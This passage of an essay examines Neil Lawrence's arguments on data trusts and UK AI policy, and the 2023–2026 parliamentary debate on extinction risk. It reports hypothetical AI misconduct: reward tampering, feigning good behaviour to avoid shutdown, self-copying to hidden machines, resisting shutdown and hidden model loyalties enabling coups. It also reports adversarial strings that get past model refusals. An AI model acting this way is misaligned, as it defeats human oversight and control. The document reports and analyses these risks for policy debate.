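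Ministers' main aim, though, is growth through competition and new services. They are also pursuing it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets them force firms to join "smart data" schemes. These extend the approach of Open Banking, which lets customers share their bank records with other services. Regulation Tomorrow's *Smart Data 2035* (2026) reports a target of at least five schemes by 2030 and 20 by 2035, with at least £36 million of investment by March 2029. Compulsory sharing would remove one obstacle for data trusts, since companies could no longer refuse. But while it helps people move their data between companies, it does not by itself give them anyone to bargain on their behalf.

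### Would data trusts work?

Few people have asked for a data trust. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations had never received a request for access to personal data, although the right had existed for over 15 years. The financial incentive is small too. According to the consultation, the competition regulator estimated that an automatic way to transfer Google search data would be worth about £1 million a year, or £10 to £20 per person, if 50,000 to 100,000 more people used it.

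Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that the state could enrol people in a publicly funded default trust, as it does with workplace pensions, and let them leave easily. This would bring in members, but it fits poorly with Lawrence's earlier argument that land societies were fair because people chose to join. He had also criticised care.data, an NHS data-sharing scheme, for offering patients only one chance to opt out. He and Delacroix acknowledge the danger of paternalism and call for regular reviews. The Open Rights Group, in *ORG responses to data intermediaries and data brokers consultations*, proposes a remedy that needs no members, in which independent bodies could act, without prior authorisation, for people whose rights a company has breached.

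It is also unclear who would pay for data trusts. medConfidential (2026), which campaigns for patient privacy, points out that the NHS has had commercial intermediaries for over 30 years. Because these intermediaries have to make a profit, they offer uses of data that others do not allow, which medConfidential calls "a race to the bottom". A trustee bound to undivided loyalty could not do that, so would need another source of income. Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether trustees should have public funding, like doctors, and who would pay for their liability insurance. In 2015 Lawrence counted governments among the data barons, so a state-funded trust would need some protection from the state.

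Bargaining power is a harder problem. A trust can put pressure on a company only if it can withdraw its members' data, and the GDPR lets companies refuse erasure when they have an overriding legitimate interest in keeping the data. Credit reference agencies are likely to use this exception. Losing a few thousand users would also have little effect on a social network with hundreds of millions. Delacroix and Lawrence expect a trust's power to grow with its membership, so new trusts would be weakest just when they needed results to attract members.

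Some data cannot belong to one member of a trust alone, such as a genome, which reveals facts about siblings and children who may never have joined. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest family trusts, in which one person entrusts genetic data for the benefit of relatives, but they do not claim to have solved the problem. The same problem affects ordinary behavioural data, because a company that has learned from millions of other users can make good guesses about someone who has withdrawn. Only rules that cover everyone can deal with this, and Delacroix and Lawrence always meant trusts to complement regulation.

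Language models further weaken the case for data trusts. Developers trained them largely on public text that no data trust controlled, and deleting a page afterwards does not remove what a model learned from it. Trustees could still bargain over data that developers want but do not have, such as medical records. But the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that a chatbot's power to persuade lies mostly with whoever trains and instructs it, and a data trust would not change that.

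### From data to software

Lawrence turned to this other source of power in *The Open Society and its AI* (2024), an essay based on a talk that February. He compares technology companies to the sorcerer's apprentice in Goethe's poem, who casts a spell he cannot control. Large software systems are too complex for one person to understand, so companies split the work among teams, and nobody knows how the whole behaves. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls this lack of understanding intellectual debt.

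In the poem, the master returns and restores order. For Lawrence, the master is the institutions of what the philosopher Karl Popper called the open society, together with the lawyers, accountants and administrators who run them. These professions used to control society's records. Now that the records are in computers, he sees software engineers as the new scribes and the big technology companies as their guilds. He names Sam Altman and OpenAI as the latest apprentices, because they want to solve society's problems with a general intelligence that OpenAI would develop, deploy and control. He calls the threat "information totalitarianism".

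One of his remedies is open development, in which outsiders can inspect the code. His example is Horizon, the faulty Fujitsu accounting system that the Post Office relied on when it wrongly prosecuted hundreds of branch managers. He argues that Fujitsu could not have kept claiming the system was robust if the software had been open source. Defence lawyers could then have hired experts to look for faults. But some Fujitsu staff already knew about errors, so concealment was as much to blame as complexity. Opening up a language model would reveal less, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and an accountant could not work out from them why the model gave a particular answer.

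He also wants professionals to be able to question the systems they use, and thinks language models that write code could help. An administrator could then examine a system without waiting for its supplier. But OpenAI and its rivals make many of the best models for this, so administrators could end up relying less on one software supplier and more on the companies Lawrence wants them to scrutinise.

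## What did he tell the government in 2023, and how did those worried about extinction answer?

In 2023 Lawrence told ministers to continue with measures already under way and not to let talk of extinction determine their priorities. He said this in a letter in June, before a House of Lords committee in September and in a blog post on the eve of the Bletchley summit. Several people who feared extinction also gave evidence to Parliament that year. One of them, Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, sat beside Lawrence and answered some of the same questions. The others responded to Lawrence's position without mentioning him.

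### The letter to the science secretary

On 6 June, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Lawrence (2023) wrote to Chloe Smith, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, to complain about the direction of the debate. He signed the letter in his roles as a government adviser. He asked her to concentrate on practical work already under way and gave four examples. The Online Safety Bill would make platforms responsible for dealing with illegal content and protecting children. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill would let the competition regulator set rules for the largest technology firms. The other two were data intermediaries and the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which gave public bodies a common form for publishing what their algorithms do.

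He also backed the White Paper's plan to rely on existing regulators while watching for new problems. On extinction he wrote only that he would "warn against being drawn into simplistic narratives around existential threats". He did not argue that the threat was unreal. But even if it was real, his four measures would have done little about it, because none of them gave anyone the power to test a frontier model or stop its release.

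MPs had already heard a version of the argument that was not simplistic. In the Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for 25 January, Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, compared training an AI with training a dog. A dog rewarded with treats behaves well until it finds the treat cupboard, and then it helps itself. Cohen expected a system clever enough to take control of its own rewards to do the same, and to put all the energy it could into keeping that control, leaving none for people. When one MP suggested switching the system off, Cohen replied, much as Bostrom had argued, that it would behave well while people could still do that. He added that it might start by copying itself to a machine nobody knew about.

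He proposed rules for only one class of AI system, agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. He thought countries would co-operate if they understood the danger. In his example, nobody would race to press a button on Mars that is labelled "geopolitical dominance" but actually kills everyone. But the example assumes that everyone knows what the button does, and governments don't have that certainty about AI.

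Cohen gave evidence with Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who, like Lawrence, works with Gaussian processes. Osborne called the bleak scenario realistic. He also warned about biased algorithms and suggested that Parliament consider banning police use of facial recognition, so he apparently took both sets of worries seriously.

### Beside Ian Hogarth in the Lords

Lawrence and Hogarth appeared together on 12 September, when a Lords committee opened an inquiry into large language models. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Lawrence brought a 3D-printed copy of a clay tablet from the ancient city of Nippur. The tablet recorded corn yields, much as a spreadsheet would. He used it to introduce his comparison of software engineers to scribes, and told the peers that the profession had great power over governments.

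He thought the future of that power would depend partly on whether companies opened their models for others to adapt. Open-source software had allowed Google to compete with Microsoft, and he believed today's dominant firms wanted closed systems to avoid a similar challenge. He warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", in which rules meant to protect the public instead protect established companies. He accepted that open models could also help people who meant harm.

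He also blamed advertising, which pays companies to hold people's attention, for much of the damage done by social media. Subscriptions would give a company more reason to provide what its customers want in the long term. Chatbot companies began with subscriptions, but OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026.

Hogarth shared the worry about private companies, but his main aim in response was to build what he called state capacity. When he arrived 11 weeks earlier, the science department had only one researcher with a machine learning background, working as a special adviser. OpenAI had assessed GPT-4's safety itself before releasing the model. Hogarth thought the company had made an earnest effort, but said the public could not keep relying on companies "marking their own homework". Since arriving, he had recruited ten specialists to make such assessments instead.

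This partly answers Lawrence's fear of regulatory capture, because a government without its own experts has to rely on what the companies tell it. Lawrence was "a little annoyed" by the suggestion that the government had no experts of its own. He had been working with it for seven years, and public money had already built a research community, most recently through a £30 million hub for responsible AI. He pointed out that the Taskforce's £100 million was spread over five years, while UKRI, the main public funder of research, had about £7 billion a year. On those figures, the Taskforce's annual funding was about 0.3 per cent of UKRI's. That supports his complaint that the Taskforce got too much attention, but it also makes it hard to claim that the Taskforce took much money from other work.

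Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, noticed that Hogarth's advisory board included the head of GCHQ and Yoshua Bengio but nobody from ethics or civil society. Hogarth pointed to a GP on the board and asked for patience. When she asked whether he was neglecting AI's opportunities, he called it "a sequencing challenge". He said he had put national security first because delay there could be harmful, and would build up other work in parallel. This is a reasonable way to run a new team, but it helps other causes only if the team gets to them, and in 2025 ministers ruled out a focus on bias for the Taskforce's successor.

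Lawrence worried that central teams acquire expertise quickly but struggle to spread it. At Amazon, he had found that machine learning worked best when specialists joined the staff who understood the problem. He did not oppose having a central team, though, and had himself pressed for AI projects with sponsors at the top of government. He also wondered why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence, since the Pentagon ran the equivalent American task force. He wanted Britain to work closely with Canada, because the United States could ignore either country on its own.

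Near the end, a peer asked whether power would lie with big technology companies or with open-source AI. Lawrence said Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, thought governments must back the large companies. Lawrence said this would amount to "autocracy by the back door". Hogarth, who had sued Ticketmaster for anti-competitive behaviour, agreed that closed models concentrate wealth and hide what went into them. But nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, and criminals had already adapted open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. Neither Lawrence nor Hogarth claimed to have a solution.

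Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a prominent voice on existential risk, spoke to the same committee a week later. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 19 September, he said that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle", and that the biggest missing piece was the ability to make long-term plans in the real world. He said some colleagues thought there might be only five years to prepare. He was more conservative, but could not say with certainty that superintelligence would take more than 20 years.

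Russell mainly proposed putting the burden of proof on developers. A nuclear regulator decides how safe a plant must be, and a company that cannot meet the standard may not build it. Developers of language models could not even guarantee that a system would not copy itself. His group had found that a string of gibberish, or an invisibly altered picture of the Eiffel Tower, could get a model to answer questions its makers had trained it to refuse. He wanted a regulator with the power to recall any system that copied itself, broke into other computers or helped terrorists make biological weapons.

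Lawrence preferred to strengthen existing regulators, but he and Russell had similar views on corporate power. Russell told the peers that technology lobbyists had blocked almost all laws affecting their business models for 50 years. He also described a path to catastrophe that sounds much like System Zero and requires no single superintelligence. AI systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might gradually make Western countries and China more hostile to each other, until the two sides fought a nuclear war without knowing why.

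### The boogeyman behind the garage

Lawrence published *Boogeyman Diplomacy* on his blog on Halloween, the day before the summit. In it, he recalled that when his son was small, the boy's Italian grandfather kept him away from a heap of broken glass, nails and lead-painted boards by telling him that a boogeyman lived behind the garage. Lawrence also wanted his son to stay away, but would have preferred him to understand the real dangers. He thought the summit was making the same mistake as the grandfather, by warning of an imaginary threat instead of explaining the real ones.

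Lawrence thought the frightening AI that the summit was discussing combined two familiar problems: a few companies control access to information, and computers make decisions about people. Competition authorities were already tackling the companies' power, and the GDPR limits automated decisions. He compared this AI to an asbestos-breathing rat living behind the garage, and wrote that the sensible course would be to deal with the rats and the asbestos separately.

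That works only if solving the two problems separately would also remove the danger, which it would not do for the system Cohen described. That system could be dangerous even if its maker had a small market share. The GDPR's main rule on automated decisions covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on individuals, and would not stop a program from copying itself to another computer.

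More competition could even make matters worse. A week before the summit, Bostrom told the Foreign Affairs Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that when many developers compete, the whole arrangement is only as strong as the least scrupulous of them. In January, Osborne had given the example of Google, which had said it would accept more risk because of pressure from OpenAI. Lawrence wanted to give smaller companies room to challenge the big ones, but Bostrom and Osborne feared what rivals would do to get ahead. Common safety standards could reduce this conflict, but they would have to be strict enough to restrain the leading companies without shutting out small ones.

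Bostrom also addressed human misuse of power. He said a dictator with access to people's messages could find pockets of resistance early, and that a campaign could already write a different message for every voter. He also thought AI was too big to belong to any one company or country. On the same panel, Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, made an argument closer to Lawrence's. She said big technology companies were promoting the talk of extinction, which risked drawing attention away from discrimination, privacy and disinformation.

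Lawrence's post also mentioned an open letter from the previous day, which the campaign group Connected by Data had organised with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. In it, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak that his summit was a missed opportunity because it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Their examples were people sacked by an algorithm or unfairly profiled when applying for a loan. Lawrence took the letter as a sign of how much credibility Sunak had lost.

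He conceded that the summit might do some good. At an earlier meeting in Paris, he had watched an American official declare that the United States would not co-operate with China on AI while China remained authoritarian. He suggested that the two countries might find it easier to agree on imagined risks than on their real differences, just as Nixon and Mao had found it easier to exchange pandas. If the summit got the two countries talking, he thought, the damage to Sunak's credibility might be worth it.

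The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi had arranged the Geneva talks at their own meeting in California, so the Bletchley summit deserves at most part of the credit. Bostrom better explained why such agreements are possible when he told MPs that China has no more wish than Britain to see the ability to make weapons of mass destruction spread. On that view, the countries were responding to a real danger they shared.

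### Did talk of extinction distract from other harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in the journal PNAS, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. In all the groups, immediate harms worried people much more than catastrophe did.

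This is good evidence that the public can hold both concerns at once. It is weaker evidence about government, where ministers have limited time and Parliament can pass only so many bills. The four measures in Lawrence's letter are a more direct test, and all of them survived.

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, a few days before the summit, and platforms' main duties took effect during 2025. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act followed in May 2024. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used it to designate Google in search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms, so the CMA can set rules for how they behave. The government made the transparency standard compulsory for central departments in 2024, but the Commons Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records had been published by January 2025. By 2026 the government had only consulted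 on data intermediaries.

The two big bills passed while ministers were most preoccupied with frontier AI, and the smaller measures moved slowly. Talk of extinction probably didn't cause the delay. Lawrence told the Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 that he had seen nothing come of the national data strategy for two years, so it had stalled well before ChatGPT appeared. Pressure for economic growth may have done more to weaken these policies. In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, because they wanted the regulator to do more for growth.

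The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee nevertheless largely took Lawrence's side. In *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), it concluded that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It quoted Lawrence on regulatory capture, which it considered a real and growing risk. It noted that capture could happen through lobbying or because officials lacked technical knowledge, so Lawrence and Hogarth had each identified part of the problem. The committee asked ministers to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy and to open their plans to systematic outside challenge.

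The peers thought it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. They called wider concerns exaggerated and said these must not distract from more urgent matters. They based this on testimony and surveys, including one survey that gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035. Their ten-year judgement was quite confident, given that they acknowledged experts had no consensus on the long-term likelihood and had heard Russell decline to rule out superintelligence within 20 years.

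The committee took lesser catastrophes more seriously, defining them as events that cause more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in financial damage. These were unlikely within three years, but there were no agreed warning signs. The peers called for compulsory safety tests on the riskiest models and thought it naive to rely on a few companies' voluntary promises. That was much closer to Russell's position than to Lawrence's letter.

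### How both sides moved

By 2025 some researchers on existential risk were writing about problems that Lawrence would recognise. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control without any AI seizing it. Governments and businesses serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to make them do so. Each step may look sensible, since a firm that refuses to automate can lose out to one that does, but the resulting loss of control could be permanent.

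Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought considered a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing power has always needed the co-operation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A leader whose AI systems could replace them would not face that check. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state, or a company insider might build a hidden loyalty into models that the government later adopts. They recommended auditing models for secret loyalties and ensuring that no small group had sole access to the most powerful ones. Their concern is very close to Lawrence's about concentrated power, but they expect much more capable machines than he does.

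Lawrence's emphasis changed too. UK Parliament lists four transcripts of his evidence to committees between September 2023 and April 2026. In the most recent, the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) for 14 April, he did not mention extinction. He criticised the idea of a global AI race, which he thought led Britain to neglect problems in health, social care and education. In *AI Policy's Missing Half*, Lawrence (2026) compared the state of AI policy to Monty Python's *Life of Brian*, in which frightened people seize on an ordinary man as their saviour.

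He told MPs that companies with something to sell dominated the advice reaching the science department. He wanted ministers to ask what citizens and small businesses needed. His university was helping planning officers in South Cambridgeshire build their own AI tools for about £20,000. Four months after that work began, he said, there was a big announcement that Google would solve planning across the country. When an MP asked whether Britain had handed AI development to billionaires with no loyalty to the state, he replied that the companies were not evil, but their interests were "clearly not aligned" with those of citizens. He asked the government to support the CMA in using its powers under the 2024 competition act, one of the measures he had named in his letter.

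He had also revised his argument about scribes, which in 2023 was a warning about the power of software engineers. Now he told MPs that the old model, in which a few companies controlled the people who could write software, was "dead", because anyone could ask a machine to write it. He expected the most important developments of the next decade to come from "orchestration", or combining AI agents to carry out a task, which he said an 11-year-old could do. Many more people would then be able to make software, though many of the agents would still run on models from the same few companies.

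Some still argued for putting extinction first. Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, called for a ban on superintelligence in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), which he wrote as he retired from the Lords. He recalled that before the first nuclear test, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations and found it extremely unlikely. Leading AI scientists, he wrote, were now telling governments that they could see no way to control a machine more intelligent than people. He expected superintelligence to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, none of which a nuclear weapon can do.

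Browne wanted Britain to prohibit the development of superintelligence within its borders and then build a coalition of states for a global ban. Such a law would need to define what it prohibits, and Cohen's 2023 proposal to regulate agents that make long-term plans with a learned model of the world is one starting point. But by 2026 Lawrence was encouraging councils and small firms to build their own AI agents, and a loosely written version of Cohen's rule could cover some of those too.
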